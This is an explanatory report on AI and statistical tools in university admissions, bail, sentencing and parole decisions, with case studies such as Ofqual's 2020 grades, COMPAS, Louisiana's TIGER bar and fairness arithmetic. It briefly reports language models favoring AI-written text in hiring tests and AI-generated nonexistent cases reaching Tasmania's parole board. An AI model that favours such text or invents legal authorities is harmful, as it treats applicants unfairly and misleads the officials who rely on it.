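GRADE's creators argued that the committee's decisions were neutral because the model gave no weight to gender or ethnicity when these were included. That shows only that gender and ethnicity added nothing to the model's other information, which included the applicant's university and whether the faculty considered it "elite", "good" or "other". Nobody seems to have audited the scores by group, so it isn't known whether GRADE disadvantaged anyone.

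### England's 2020 exam grades

British universities usually make offers that depend on A-levels, the exams that pupils take at 18. The pandemic canceled the 2020 exams, so England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used a statistical model to set the grades. It was a formula, with no machine learning, and it worked in four main steps:

1. Teachers gave each pupil a predicted grade and ranked the pupils in each subject.
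2. The model took the grades that earlier pupils at the school had received in that subject.
3. It adjusted this distribution if the 2020 pupils had done better or worse in earlier exams than their predecessors.
4. It handed out the resulting grades in rank order.

Suppose one in ten chemistry pupils at a school usually got an A and nobody got an A*, the top grade. If the school's 20 chemistry pupils in 2020 had earlier results similar to those of previous pupils, the top two would get As, whatever their teachers had predicted, and even an exceptional pupil could not get an A*.

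A past grade distribution means little for a class of three, so the model used teachers' grades for groups of about five or fewer and a mixture of the two for groups of up to about 15. Teachers' grades were generous on average, which helped pupils in small classes. Private schools had more small classes, and their share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points from the year before, compared with 0.3 at sixth-form and further education colleges.

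The model set 39.1% of A-level grades in England below the teachers' predictions, mostly by one grade. Pupils received their grades on August 13, and some lost university places as a result. After protests, the government and Ofqual withdrew the calculated grades on August 17 and gave each pupil the teacher's grade unless the calculated one was higher. UCAS, the national admissions service, found that about 15,000 people rejected by their first-choice university now met the conditions of its offer.

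Ofqual had reason to adjust the teachers' predictions, which would have raised the share of A and A* grades from about a quarter to about 38%. Its model kept national results close to those of earlier years, but even when a school's overall grades were realistic, they could go to the wrong pupils. Teachers knew the pupils best, but outside small classes the model used only their rankings of pupils, not their predicted grades. Pupils couldn't appeal for themselves, and schools could appeal only on narrow grounds, such as the use of wrong data.

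### A second reader at Virginia Tech

Virginia Tech has given AI a smaller role. Each applicant writes four short essays, and until 2025 two people scored each one on a 12-point scale. AI has since replaced one of the two readers. Virginia Tech (2025) says that a second person reads the essay if the two scores differ by more than two points, whereas the old system called in another reader only if they differed by more than four. Admissions staff make the final decisions.

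The university received 57,622 applications for about 7,000 places in the last year of the old system. Gecker (2025) reported for the Associated Press, in *After mass AI college-cheating freakout*, that the AI can scan around 250,000 essays in under an hour and that the university expects to save at least 8,000 hours. At two minutes an essay, one human reading of every essay takes about 7,700 hours, so the estimate leaves almost no time for settling disagreements. Having a second person read a fifth of the essays would take about 1,500 hours.

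Faster decisions are the main result reported so far. Virginia Tech expected to send decisions in late January 2026, a month earlier than usual, and Bloomberg Law's *Colleges Are Letting AI Bots Help Make Decisions on Who to Admit* (2026) included it among the colleges where AI was speeding up decisions. In its announcements, the university doesn't say how often the AI and human readers disagree, or whose score the second person tends to support.

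Because a person scores every essay, this arrangement is much safer than the one at St George's. It should catch a tired reader who gives a 5 to an essay worth a 9, but not a preference that the reader and the AI share. They could share one because the university trained the AI on past applicants' essays. If both undervalue essays about part-time jobs, their scores will agree and no one else will read those essays.

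### Wrong grades in Cortex

Even software that only gathers information can harm an applicant. American medical graduates apply for residencies, the hospital posts where they train as specialists, and many residency programs read the applications in Cortex, a tool made by Thalamus. Cortex became free in July 2025 to all programs using the national application service, according to the Association of American Medical Colleges. Medical schools use more than 40 grading scales, so Cortex extracts the grades from each transcript and shows how they compare with other students' grades.

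That fall, users found that some of the extracted grades were wrong. Thalamus' *A Community Update on Cortex Transcript Normalization* (2025) attributed the errors to text-recognition software misreading poor or misaligned scans. The company said that it had received only ten reports of inaccurate grades, that Cortex was now more than 99.3% accurate, and that reviewers had found the right grade on the official transcript in every reported case. It had earlier explained in *Cortex Core Clerkship Grades and Transcript Normalization* (2025) that programs couldn't sort or automatically reject applicants by the extracted grades.

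These assurances are weaker than they sound. People can report only the errors they notice, so the reported cases are weak evidence about reviewers who never opened the transcript. There may be many such reviewers. An analysis of more than 6,400 residency applications, cited in *Artificial Intelligence in Fellowship Leadership*, found that nearly half didn't get a full, holistic review, which may be partly because of the burden of reviewing. An error rate of 0.7% per grade also affects more than 0.7% of applicants. If each applicant had seven grades and errors were scattered at random, about 5% of applicants would have at least one wrong grade. The true share is probably lower, because a bad scan tends to spoil several grades on the same transcript.

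Applicants would have spotted a wrong grade immediately, but they couldn't see what Cortex showed. Thalamus didn't contact all of them, saying it wanted to avoid unnecessary panic. It promised that, starting with the season that begins in July 2026, applicants would be able to check their extracted grades in a portal.

### Admission without an application decision

Direct admission schemes accept everyone who meets a published standard, such as a minimum grade average. Idaho started a statewide program in 2015. Students with high enough grades or test scores got into all eight of the state's public colleges and universities, and other high school graduates got into six. *Extra Credit* (Mangrum, 2026) describes a program through which students could get automatic admission to more than a dozen Virginia colleges. The Common App, a website for applying to many colleges at once, runs the program.

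These schemes reject nobody, so students below the standard can still apply in the usual way, and a student whose grade is entered wrongly loses an early offer but can still get a place. Students can also compare their own grades with the published standard, which applicants to St George's could not do with their scores.

Direct admission suits colleges with room for everyone who qualifies. Virginia Tech would have to set a very high standard to fill 7,000 places this way. The benefits of direct admission may also be modest. In an experiment in four states, the education researchers Taylor Odle and Jennifer Delaney found that offers of direct admission made students 2.7 percentage points more likely to apply to college, but no more likely to enroll.

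### Essays written with AI

An essay is useful evidence only if strong and weak applicants tend to write different ones. If 60% of strong applicants and 20% of weak ones write a polished essay, a polished essay triples the odds that its writer is strong. If AI raises those shares to 90% and 80%, a polished essay raises the odds by only an eighth.

*The Digital Divide in Generative AI* (Lee, Borchers and colleagues, 2026) examined 81,663 applications to a selective American university. In 2020, admitted applicants used slightly more varied vocabulary and more complex sentences than rejected ones. By 2024, these differences had largely disappeared. They had been narrowing before ChatGPT came out, so AI may not be the only cause. The study measured only style, not whether the essays still differed in content.

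The researchers also estimated how closely each essay resembled AI writing. Average scores in 2024 were about 0.10 for applicants who qualified for a fee waiver because of low income, and 0.08 for others. Among applicants with similar grades and test scores, those with more AI-like essays did worse. At a score of 0.13, the odds of getting in or onto the waiting list were about 22% lower for fee-waiver applicants and 11% lower for others. This doesn't show that AI use caused the rejections, because the detector can't establish who used AI, and applicants who relied on it heavily may have had weaker applications in ways that weren't recorded.

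The rules for applicants on using AI are confusing. In *AI Literacy and the New Admissions Disadvantage* (2026), Finn Anderson, who teaches writing to low-income applicants, notes that the Common App treats AI-generated content as fraud, while some colleges encourage students to use AI to support their own ideas. Anderson adds that colleges don't usually explain how they detect AI-generated content, so students try to learn what AI prose sounds like to avoid it.

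Some universities have responded by asking for less writing. In summer 2026, Georgia Tech joined the University of Georgia in dropping its supplemental essays, though applicants still submit the main Common App essay. According to 95.5 WSB's *Georgia Tech joins UGA in dropping additional application essays* (2026), Georgia Tech wanted to simplify the process and said the change came as AI use and application numbers were rising. Virginia Tech faced similar growth and automated half of the reading instead. That choice is riskier if applicants' writing keeps changing, because the AI was trained on earlier essays. Some language models have also favored AI-written text in hiring tests.

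Gecker reports that Caltech uses an AI chatbot to interview applicants on video about the research projects they submit, and that faculty review the recordings. The interviews give Caltech new evidence that is harder to fake than an essay, and professors can judge the answers directly.

### Whether the students do better

Developers mostly checked these systems against human judgments. Franglen compared his program with the selection panel, and Waters and Miikkulainen compared GRADE with the admissions committee. Neither comparison shows whether the chosen students did better than other applicants would have.

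*Using artificial intelligence to assess personal qualities in college admissions* is a rare study that includes later outcomes. Research assistants and admissions officers marked 3,131 essays about activities and jobs for seven personal qualities, and the researchers trained language models to do the same. In a national sample of 309,594 applicants, adding the models' scores to other information improved predictions of who would graduate within six years. The study came out in 2023, so its essays must predate ChatGPT, and the same scores might be less predictive now. The study also didn't test whether using the scores would help a college admit better students.

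A large university could test this with the kind of lottery that would suit an employer. It would assess applicants by two methods, one using two human readers and the other using one reader and the AI. It would then admit at random from the applicants favored by only one method, and compare the grades and graduation rates of the two groups. Detecting a rise in graduation from 85% to 88% would take about 2,000 students in each group. Few employers could reach that number, but a university with 57,622 applicants might within a few years.

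Universities can also learn more than employers about how the people they reject turn out, because most of those people study somewhere else. National enrollment records could show whether they graduated, though graduation rates vary between colleges. England may already have useful data from 2020, when some students got into university only because the government restored their teachers' grades. Researchers could compare these students' degree results with those of others on the same courses whose calculated grades had been high enough for admission.

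## What judges and parole boards do with risk scores

Illinois started giving its parole board statistical forecasts in 1933, but most of the evidence on how officials use such scores comes from studies of judges. Courts decide far more cases than parole boards do, and researchers can find out within months whether a defendant released on bail came back to court.

### How bail and sentencing differ from parole

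A bail judge deals with people who have not been convicted, often in a hearing that lasts minutes, and has to predict only what they will do before trial. At sentencing, a judge mainly decides how much punishment the crime deserves, and the risk of another crime is one consideration among several. A parole board sees someone who has already served years of a sentence and will stay in prison unless the board releases them.

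A parole board has a thick file and usually holds a hearing, so it has more information beyond the score than a bail judge does. This should make its overrides better. But it gets slower feedback, because the people it releases may take years to reoffend.

### Showing a judge the score

In the Dane County bail trial, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) alone made more errors than the judge. The trial also tested the PSA as advice to the judge. The interim data cover 1,891 cases. In 948 randomly chosen cases, the judge saw the PSA's recommendation on cash bail. In the other 943, the judge didn't see it, but the researchers knew what it was. Ben-Michael and colleagues published these counts.

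| | Judge didn't see the recommendation | Judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision agreed with the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Cash bail required when recommended | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| Cash bail required when not recommended | 14.9% | 11.4% |
| Cash bail required overall | 25.2% | 25.6% |

Seeing the PSA's recommendation raised the judge's rate of agreement with it by only 5.6 percentage points, from about 70% to 75.5%. Agreement was already high without it, presumably because the judge's decisions and the recommendations both took account of the defendant's criminal record. Seeing the recommendation hardly changed how many people had to post cash bail, but it shifted the requirement somewhat toward defendants with higher PSA risk scores.

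The judge's error rate stayed the same. The researchers could establish this despite selective labels because they chose at random which cases would include the recommendation. Suppose each of two groups of 1,000 defendants includes the same unknown number, N, who would behave well if released without bail.

| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Released without bail and behaved well | 600 | 620 |
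| Released without bail and got into trouble | 150 | 130 |
| Had to post bail unnecessarily | N − 600 | N − 620 |

In this invented example, the judge with the score wrongly releases 20 fewer people and wrongly requires bail from 20 fewer, so errors fall by 40 whatever N is. In Dane County, the difference in errors was too small to distinguish from zero, as would happen if the recommendation worsened about as many decisions as it improved.

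The score may have had effects that this analysis misses. For example, Ben-Michael and colleagues left out drug testing and monitoring, which the judge could also order. Some defendants paid cash bail and went home, so an error here doesn't always mean unnecessary time in jail.

### Effects that faded

In 2011, Kentucky made risk assessment mandatory in bail decisions. Megan Stevenson studied the results in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), using records of more than a million criminal cases. Judges changed how they set bail, but the share of defendants released before trial rose only slightly, and missed court dates and new crimes rose too. Over time, judges returned to their old habits.

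In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and the economist Jennifer Doleac report a similar finding from Virginia. Since 2002, the state's judges have seen a risk score for many people convicted of drug, fraud and theft offenses for whom the sentencing guidelines recommend jail or prison. If the score is low enough, the guidelines recommend an alternative such as probation instead. Judges responded to the scores by giving longer sentences to people with higher scores and shorter sentences to people with lower ones. But Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

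Judges systematically gave young defendants more lenient sentences than their risk scores implied. Age is one of the best predictors of reoffending, so young people tend to get high risk scores. But courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency, because a 19-year-old seems less to blame than a 40-year-old for the same crime.

A researcher who counted only new crimes would record a judge's leniency toward young defendants as bad prediction, though the judge may have understood the risk and accepted it. Stevenson and Doleac think earlier studies may have overestimated judges' prediction errors for this reason. This leniency also limits what a risk score can achieve, because judges who refuse to hold youth against a defendant are ignoring one of the most informative facts in the score. Parole boards could face the same conflict, since many scores count an early first arrest against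 a prisoner, while a board member may see it as evidence of a bad childhood.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from their review that risk scores have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing, and that judges override them often. The Kentucky and Virginia results suggest that a court should keep measuring these effects after the first year.

### The few judges whose overrides helped

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendations. When judges overrode it, 90% of them did worse than the algorithm, and most made overrides that were no better than random. The other 10% outperformed the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

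Dyevre and Shahvaroughi divide what a judge knows and an algorithm doesn't into useful information, such as a gang tattoo, and noise, such as the defendant's demeanor or the judge's own fatigue. Angelova and colleagues found suggestive evidence that the successful judges made more use of the useful information. These judges were also less likely to overreact to dramatic events. A judge has reason to depart from the score after learning that a defendant has just started drug treatment, but not after seeing news of a terrible, unrelated crime.

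In the hiring study by Hoffman and colleagues, managers who overruled the test more often made worse hires, which might be a reason for employers to discourage overrides in general. In the bail study, though, some judges made good overrides, which a ban would also prevent. A court could instead try to identify those judges and give them more discretion.

Parole boards would struggle to tell which members are good at overriding risk scores. Suppose a board knows that 24 of a member's 40 overrides were right. A member who tossed a coin each time would do at least that well about 13% of the time, so if eight members did this, at least one would probably look talented by luck. In practice the board would know even less, because it can check only the overrides that led to a release.

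### Recommendations and blame

A score can also change a decision without giving the judge new information. Unlike unnecessary detentions, wrongful releases make the news, so a judge who wants to avoid criticism has a reason to jail people in doubtful cases.

Alex Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* uses a natural experiment in Kentucky to test whether a recommendation weakens that incentive. Judges received an explicit recommendation to be lenient in some cases but not in others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient bail decisions by 40%. Albright's explanation is that judges could defend themselves if a defendant they released committed a crime, because release had been the official recommendation.

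The economist could observe judges' decisions but not their motives, so the explanation is less certain than the effect. Judges may also have taken the recommendation as what the legislature wanted. Either way, an organization that writes "release" next to a score is influencing the decision as well as supplying a forecast.

This could matter a great deal in parole, where boards fear the same headlines. A recommendation to release might encourage a nervous board to grant parole to people it already thought were safe. A recommendation to refuse would probably discourage the board from granting parole, because a member who ignored it would get even more blame if the person reoffended.

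### Parole scores as advice

Parole systems have given scores very different amounts of power.

| Role of the score | Example | If the board disagrees with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Pennsylvania | It decides as it thinks best |
| Guideline | US Parole Commission | It can depart but must give reasons |
| Automatic bar | Louisiana | It never hears the case |

Pennsylvania's parole board uses forecasts from a random forest, a machine learning method that combines the predictions of many decision trees. The forecasts classify prisoners as likely to be arrested for a violent crime, likely to be arrested only for a nonviolent crime, or unlikely to be arrested at all. Richard Berk, a criminologist and statistician who helped develop the forecasts, studied their effects in *An Impact Assessment of Machine Learning Risk Forecasts on Parole Board Decisions and Recidivism* (2017).

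When the system was new, board members had forecasts for only some cases, and Berk considered the selection of those cases close to random. The forecasts had no apparent effect on the overall release rate, but they seemed to change which prisoners the board released. Berk concluded that, on balance, they reduced new arrests for both violent and nonviolent crime.

Changing who gets out can prevent violent arrests even if the number released stays the same. Suppose a board releases 60 of every 100 prisoners. Because of the forecasts, it refuses five people who each have a 20% chance of a violent arrest and releases five others who each have a 5% chance. That prevents 0.75 violent arrests per 100 hearings (5 × 0.15), or 75 a year for a board with 10,000 hearings.

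The result is encouraging, but the evidence on new arrests is weaker than the evidence on the board's decisions. For arrests, Berk had to use a variant of regression discontinuity, which compares people on either side of a cut-off, instead of near-random assignment. He had also worked on the system he was evaluating. Still, the board seems to have benefited more from its forecasts than the Dane County judge did from the PSA. One possible reason is that the forecasts separated violent from nonviolent crime, a distinction board members can use directly, whereas the PSA trial's recommendation combined several risks into a choice between two kinds of bail.

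Prison staff in Catalonia have used a system called RisCanvi since 2009. They fill in a list of risk factors, and the software rates the prisoner's risk of several outcomes, including violence after release and breaking the conditions of temporary leave. Staff can change a rating they disagree with, but they do so in only about 3% of cases, according to published reports. In Dane County, the judge departed from the Public Safety Assessment's recommendation in 24.5% of the cases where the judge could see it.

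Staff may change so few ratings because they trust the software too much, a form of automation bias, or because the ratings are usually reasonable. They may also have already influenced the rating through the answers they enter into the software, some of which require judgment. A psychologist who thinks a prisoner is dangerous may record him as impulsive and then have no reason to change the result. A low override rate can therefore hide a lot of human influence. It also covers only the rating, not the release decision, which involves other officials and a judge.

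### Guidelines with written reasons

In the early 1970s, the US Parole Board, which became the US Parole Commission in 1976, adopted guidelines based on a point scale called the Salient Factor Score. The original scale had nine items and a maximum of 11 points, and a higher score meant a lower risk. A prisoner gained points for having no earlier convictions, for example, or for finishing high school. Officials looked up the score and the seriousness of the crime in a table, which gave a range of months that a prisoner with good conduct should normally serve.

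The commission could go above or below the range, but it had to give the prisoner written reasons, which the prisoner could challenge. The score therefore had more influence than advice would have had, because officials had less to explain when they stayed within the range. Most decisions stayed within the guidelines.

An agency can also use written reasons to see which facts officials keep citing when they depart from the guidelines, and consider adding those facts, much as Meehl's argument about broken legs suggests. But requiring reasons doesn't guarantee good overrides, since the judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied could probably have written plausible reasons for most of their bad ones.

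Congress abolished parole for federal crimes committed from November 1987 onward, so the commission now deals with a shrinking number of older cases and some special groups. The design is still a useful compromise because it left the final decision with people while making prisoners with similar records and crimes much more likely to serve similar time.

### Louisiana's automatic bar

Under a 2024 Louisiana law, a prisoner who would otherwise be eligible for parole can't go before the board unless a computerized system called TIGER rates him as a low risk. Lawmakers also abolished parole for nearly everyone who commits a crime on or after August 1, 2024, so the requirement mostly affects people who committed their crimes before then.

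In April 2025, ProPublica and Verite News reported on Calvin Alexander, a nearly blind 70-year-old who uses a wheelchair. He was more than halfway through a 20-year sentence for drug offenses. He had taken anger management classes, learned a trade, enrolled in drug treatment and kept a clean disciplinary record. Two months before his parole hearing, prison officials wrote that he was no longer eligible, because TIGER had rated him a moderate risk.

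According to ProPublica, about 13,000 people, nearly half of the state's prisoners, had moderate or high ratings, though some would not have been eligible for parole anyway. The system's developers designed it to help prison staff decide which classes or counseling a prisoner needed. Under the new law, prisoners with a moderate rating, which used to lead to more help, no longer get a parole hearing where they could show that the help had worked.

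Alexander's case closely resembles Meehl's broken-leg example. His disabilities are easy to verify and plainly relevant to what he could do outside prison. A board that used the score as advice could have weighed them, and one that used it as a guideline could have cited them as its reason for departing from it. In Louisiana, no board member had the opportunity. The score can also only hurt a prisoner, because a low rating gets him a hearing, which he may still lose. This is the reverse of a protocol in which AI may accept people but never reject them. Louisiana's rule also gives the score the determinative role that Wisconsin's Supreme Court ruled out at sentencing.

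A moderate rating is weak evidence about any one prisoner. Suppose 35% of people with that rating would be arrested again after release. The bar would then keep in prison 65 people who wouldn't be arrested again for every 35 who would. A board couldn't identify all 65, but it could identify some, and a few would be as obvious as Alexander.

### Scores that a prisoner can't improve

TIGER relies heavily on facts from before the prison sentence, such as criminal history and age at first arrest. ProPublica reported that a prisoner's efforts at rehabilitation do not affect the score. Many other risk scores work similarly.

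| Item | Points on arrival | Points ten years later |
|---|---|---|
| First arrested before age 18 | 3 | 3 |
| Four or more earlier convictions | 3 | 3 |
| Out of work when arrested | 2 | 2 |
| **Total** | **8** | **8** |

Nothing this prisoner does can lower his score of eight, so he cannot reach four. Even if he finishes a degree, gives up drugs and never breaks a rule, he will still have eight points when he becomes eligible for parole. On some scales, a conviction for something he did in prison could add points.

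Developers have good reasons to use such facts. Court records are fairly reliable, a prisoner can't fake his age at first arrest, and past crimes help predict future ones. Rehabilitation is harder to measure. A prisoner may attend a class only to impress the board, and prisoners with no classes available would all look unmotivated. A score built from old facts can therefore be reasonably accurate on average but useless for telling whether a particular person has changed.

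The Salient Factor Score moved in this direction too. The original version gave points for education, recent employment and a plan to live with a spouse or children, and a prisoner could at least work on his education and living plans. By 1981, the commission had dropped all three. The score didn't have to reflect a prisoner's progress, because a separate rule let the commission bring forward his release date for outstanding achievements in prison programs.

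An automatic bar removes those other parts. It also gives prisoners who take part in programs to win release less reason to do so. A state that wanted to keep the bar could add current facts to the score, such as years without a serious disciplinary offense, and recalculate it before each eligibility date. The state would have to check that the new items still helped predict risk, and prisoners would need a way to correct errors in them.

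### AI and early release in England and Wales

On October 1, 2026, a new early release scheme began in England and Wales, where prisons were at 98% of usable capacity. Xinhua's *Early release of prisoners begins in England, Wales under new scheme* (2026) reports that around 700 people left on the first day and that about 4,500 are due to leave early by June 2027. Eligible prisoners now serve a third of their sentence in custody, down from 40% or 50%. Someone with a three-year sentence, for example, is released after 12 months instead of a little over 14 months or 18 months.

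The Institute for Government's *How will the new prison early release scheme work?* explains that the UK government's scheme comes from sentencing law and applies to most adults on standard sentences. Software does not choose who leaves, though a headline such as The National's *UK government early prisoner release scheme boosted by AI* (2026) could give that impression. The scheme is closer to the fixed release dates that some critics of prediction would prefer. In an August letter to a parliamentary committee, Norris (2026), the Lord Chancellor, wrote that the scheme excludes offenders on extended sentences, whom a court has judged dangerous. They must serve at least two-thirds of their custodial term, and can leave before the end of it only if the Parole Board decides that they are safe to manage in the community.

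The UK government has used AI mainly to help carry out releases correctly. Prisoners' Advice Service's *Government plans 'digital overhaul' of prison system to combat mistaken releases* (2026) cites an independent review that found 179 mistaken releases in the year to March 2026. According to the UK Government's *Prisons and probation*, a new tool extracts key details from emailed court warrants so that they reach the right prison promptly, and another links data in prisoners' records. Neither tool makes a forecast, and staff can check a date or a name against the warrant, so errors are much easier to catch than a bad estimate of someone's risk. The figure of 179 includes only people released too early. An audit of these tools should also count anyone they helped to keep in prison too long, since the public is less likely to hear about those cases.

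*Over 1,300 people profiled daily by Ministry of Justice AI system*, by the civil liberties group Statewatch, reports that officials in England and Wales completed 9,420 assessments of reoffending risk in a single week. Statewatch says prisoners have been unable to challenge false information stored in the system, which the government planned to replace with a new tool in 2026. For a prisoner who still needs the Parole Board's approval, a wrong entry could matter more than any change to the formula, because it may affect both the score and the judgment of the people reading the file.

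In April 2026, the prison and probation service also launched an AI transcription tool nationally. The UK Government reports strong uptake and early evidence of less paperwork. Probation officers write reports for parole hearings, so a transcription error could reach the board in an officer's report, with no sign that software had introduced it.

### Invented cases in Tasmania

In Tasmania, false AI output reached a parole board. Susan Neill-Fraser, who was convicted of murdering her partner and has always maintained her innocence, left prison on parole in 2022. Two years later the board added a condition that barred her from telling the media that she was innocent or wrongfully convicted, and in 2025 it broadened the ban. The Queenslander's *Murderer's 'gag order' lifted after AI error discovered* (2026) reports that the board had relied on a "rationale document" by its secretary, which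 cited nonexistent cases and AI-invented examples of similar conditions elsewhere.

Neill-Fraser challenged the condition in court, and the problem came to light. The board withdrew the condition in August 2026, and the Supreme Court of Tasmania formally lifted it on September 15. The invented cases were only one of the problems. Justice Stephen Estcourt found that the board had denied her procedural fairness and that the condition was legally unreasonable and created uncertainty, according to The Point's *Fake AI-generated case law used to justify media ban on Sue Neill-Fraser*.

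AI supplied material for an argument, which the people with the authority to decide accepted. It didn't estimate her risk or take part in the decision to release her. The case is a warning about human-only decisions as much as AI-assisted ones, because a board that has never bought an AI tool can still receive AI-generated text from its staff, a lawyer or a prisoner. Anyone with access to a legal database could have found that the cases weren't in it, but the error remained until someone with a lawyer and a reason to look took the board to court.

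Tasmania's government has since commissioned an independent review of the board. The review will examine any instances in which someone presented inaccurate or unreliable AI-generated material to the board, and how the board analyzes the information it receives (Carolino, 2026, *Tasmania Parole Board to undergo independent review of governance*). The reviewer could find out whether this was an isolated case.

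### What parole boards haven't tested

Berk's study is the closest thing to a trial of risk scores in parole, but it covers only one board and one forecasting method. A board could run a stronger test by showing members the score in a random half of hearings, as the Dane County researchers did with bail. The same calculation would then show whether the score reduced errors, and the board wouldn't have to release anyone it thought dangerous.

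A large state could run such a trial, but it would be slow. Suppose 15% of hearings end in a release followed by a new arrest, and using the score would cut that to 12%. The board would need about 2,000 hearings in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It could hold those hearings within a year or two, but would then have to wait several more years to see who was arrested. It would also have to count successful releases, because otherwise it could appear to improve just by refusing more people.

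The trial could also compare ways of using the score. Some panels would get a number, others a number with a recommendation, and others a recommendation they could reject only by giving written reasons. Nobody knows which of these would help parole boards make the best overrides. Albright's result suggests that the wording of a recommendation matters, but it may not apply to parole boards, whose decisions are usually less hurried than a bail judge's and whose members may share the blame.

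Language models raise a different problem, because a parole board may use one to summarize a prisoner's file without any risk score. Researchers could give some board members the summary and others the full file, then compare their decisions. They should also put a few important facts, such as a canceled drug program, into invented files and count how often the summaries leave them out.

Researchers could use Louisiana's law to compare prisoners just below the cut-off, who can have a hearing, with those just above it, who can't. The two groups should pose nearly the same risk. Counting how many of the first group the board releases, and how many of those are arrested again, would give a rough idea of how many arrests the bar on hearings prevents and how many people it keeps in prison unnecessarily. Researchers would learn less about people with much higher scores, and they couldn't tell from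 this comparison whether a man in Alexander's condition belonged in either group.

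## Whether AI makes selection fairer between groups

Louisiana's cut-off keeps some people in prison who would not have committed another crime. Such mistakes can be more common for one racial group than for another, even if a risk score's high-risk label is equally reliable for both. The best-known argument about this began in 2016 and concerned COMPAS, a risk score that the company Northpointe sold to courts.

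### The dispute over COMPAS

ProPublica's reporters obtained COMPAS scores for people awaiting trial in Broward County, Florida, and checked which of them were arrested again within two years. Scores run from 1 to 10. The reporters treated a score of 5 or more, which Northpointe labels medium or high, as a prediction that the person would reoffend. The table uses the counts from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*.

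| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Share who reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Rated higher risk, among those who didn't reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Rated low risk, among those who reoffended | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those rated higher risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the gap in false positive rates, 45% against 23%, that the score was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, now called equivant, "unequivocally rejects" that conclusion in its *Response to ProPublica*. The company bases its defense on the last row, which shows that about 60% of people rated higher-risk reoffended, whether they were Black or white, so a judge could read the rating the same way for both.

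ProPublica and Northpointe divided the same count of errors by different totals. COMPAS rated 805 Black defendants who didn't reoffend as higher risk. They were 45% of Black defendants who didn't reoffend, which was ProPublica's measure, and 37% of Black defendants rated higher risk, which was Northpointe's. For white defendants, the figures were 23% and 41%. So the error rate was higher for Black defendants on ProPublica's measure and slightly higher for white defendants on Northpointe's.

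### Why the measures conflict

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that this conflict follows from arithmetic. For any group of people:

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

- p is the base rate, the share of the group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people labeled high-risk who reoffend.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the score labels low-risk.
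- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people who don't reoffend whom the score labels high-risk.

In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the score correctly labels a share (1 − FNR) of them high-risk. For every correct high-risk label, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. The false positive rate is the number of wrong high-risk labels divided by the (1 − p)N people who don't reoffend.

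The table applies this to two groups of 1,000 people. In both, PPV is 0.6 and FNR is 0.4.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Labeled high-risk and reoffend | 300 | 180 |
| Labeled high-risk and don't reoffend | 200 | 120 |
| Don't reoffend, in total | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

The same share of people labeled high-risk reoffend in both groups, and the score misses the same share of reoffenders. Yet people who don't reoffend are more than twice as likely to be labeled high-risk in the first group as in the second. When base rates differ, no developer can equalize all three measures unless the score never labels anyone high-risk who doesn't reoffend. Replacing COMPAS with a parole board that has never seen a score would not remove this conflict, because the mathematical relationship between the measures depends only on decisions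 and outcomes.

In Broward County, the difference in base rates of recidivism was enough to produce most of the gap in false positive rates that ProPublica found. If the scores had had the same positive predictive value and false negative rate for white defendants as for Black defendants, the false positive rate for white defendants would have been about 27%, still far below the 45% for Black defendants.

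### What the identity leaves open

The identity doesn't show which measure ought to be equal. A board member wants a label that means the same thing for every prisoner. A prisoner who would be harmless if released has more reason to care about the false positive rate, and Chouldechova calculates how a gap in that rate affects such people. If a high-risk label always adds 12 months in custody, the 0.214 gap in Broward County implies that harmless Black defendants would serve about 2.6 months longer on average than harmless white ones (12 × 0.214). If the label led to a place in a drug program instead, the same gap would benefit harmless Black defendants.

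No particular gap in error rates is unavoidable. A developer could give Black and white defendants the same false positive rate and equally reliable high-risk labels, but Chouldechova estimates that the score would then miss about 70% of Black reoffenders, up from 28%. She thinks letting the label's reliability differ between groups may be better in some cases, since even a small difference allows a much wider range of error rates. One way is to set a separate cut-off for each race. Two people with the same score could then get different labels because of their race, which many people would call discrimination.

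The base rates are also open to doubt because they count arrests rather than crimes. In the FBI figures that Chouldechova cites, police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If 40% of people in each of two groups reoffend, but police catch three-quarters of the reoffenders in one group and half in the other, the recorded base rates will be 30% and 20%, and the data will count the reoffenders they miss as people who didn't reoffend.

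*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a further problem with ProPublica's data. A processing mistake had inflated the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting it barely changes the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds. But both sides had accepted that about 60% of people with a higher-risk rating reoffended. With the corrected base rate and the same error rates, that figure falls to about 52%.

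### Adverse impact and the four-fifths rule

Employers can seldom calculate these error rates, because they don't know how the people they rejected would have done. American regulators have instead compared selection rates to look for adverse impact, which means that one group's rate is markedly below that of the most-selected group. Under the four-fifths rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), agencies generally look for a rate below 80% of the highest group's.

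If an employer shortlists 60 of 200 men and 33 of 150 women, the rates are 30% and 22%. Dividing 22 by 30 gives 0.73, which is below the rule's threshold of 0.8. Shortlisting three more women would raise the ratio to exactly 0.8, so in small groups the result can depend on a few people. The rule also doesn't measure whether applicants were qualified. An employer could pass by shortlisting unqualified women, or fail because few of the women who applied were qualified.

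A low ratio isn't illegal by itself. Title VII, the main US law against job discrimination, uses a three-step test. The person suing must show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer can answer that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. The person suing can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with a smaller disparity.

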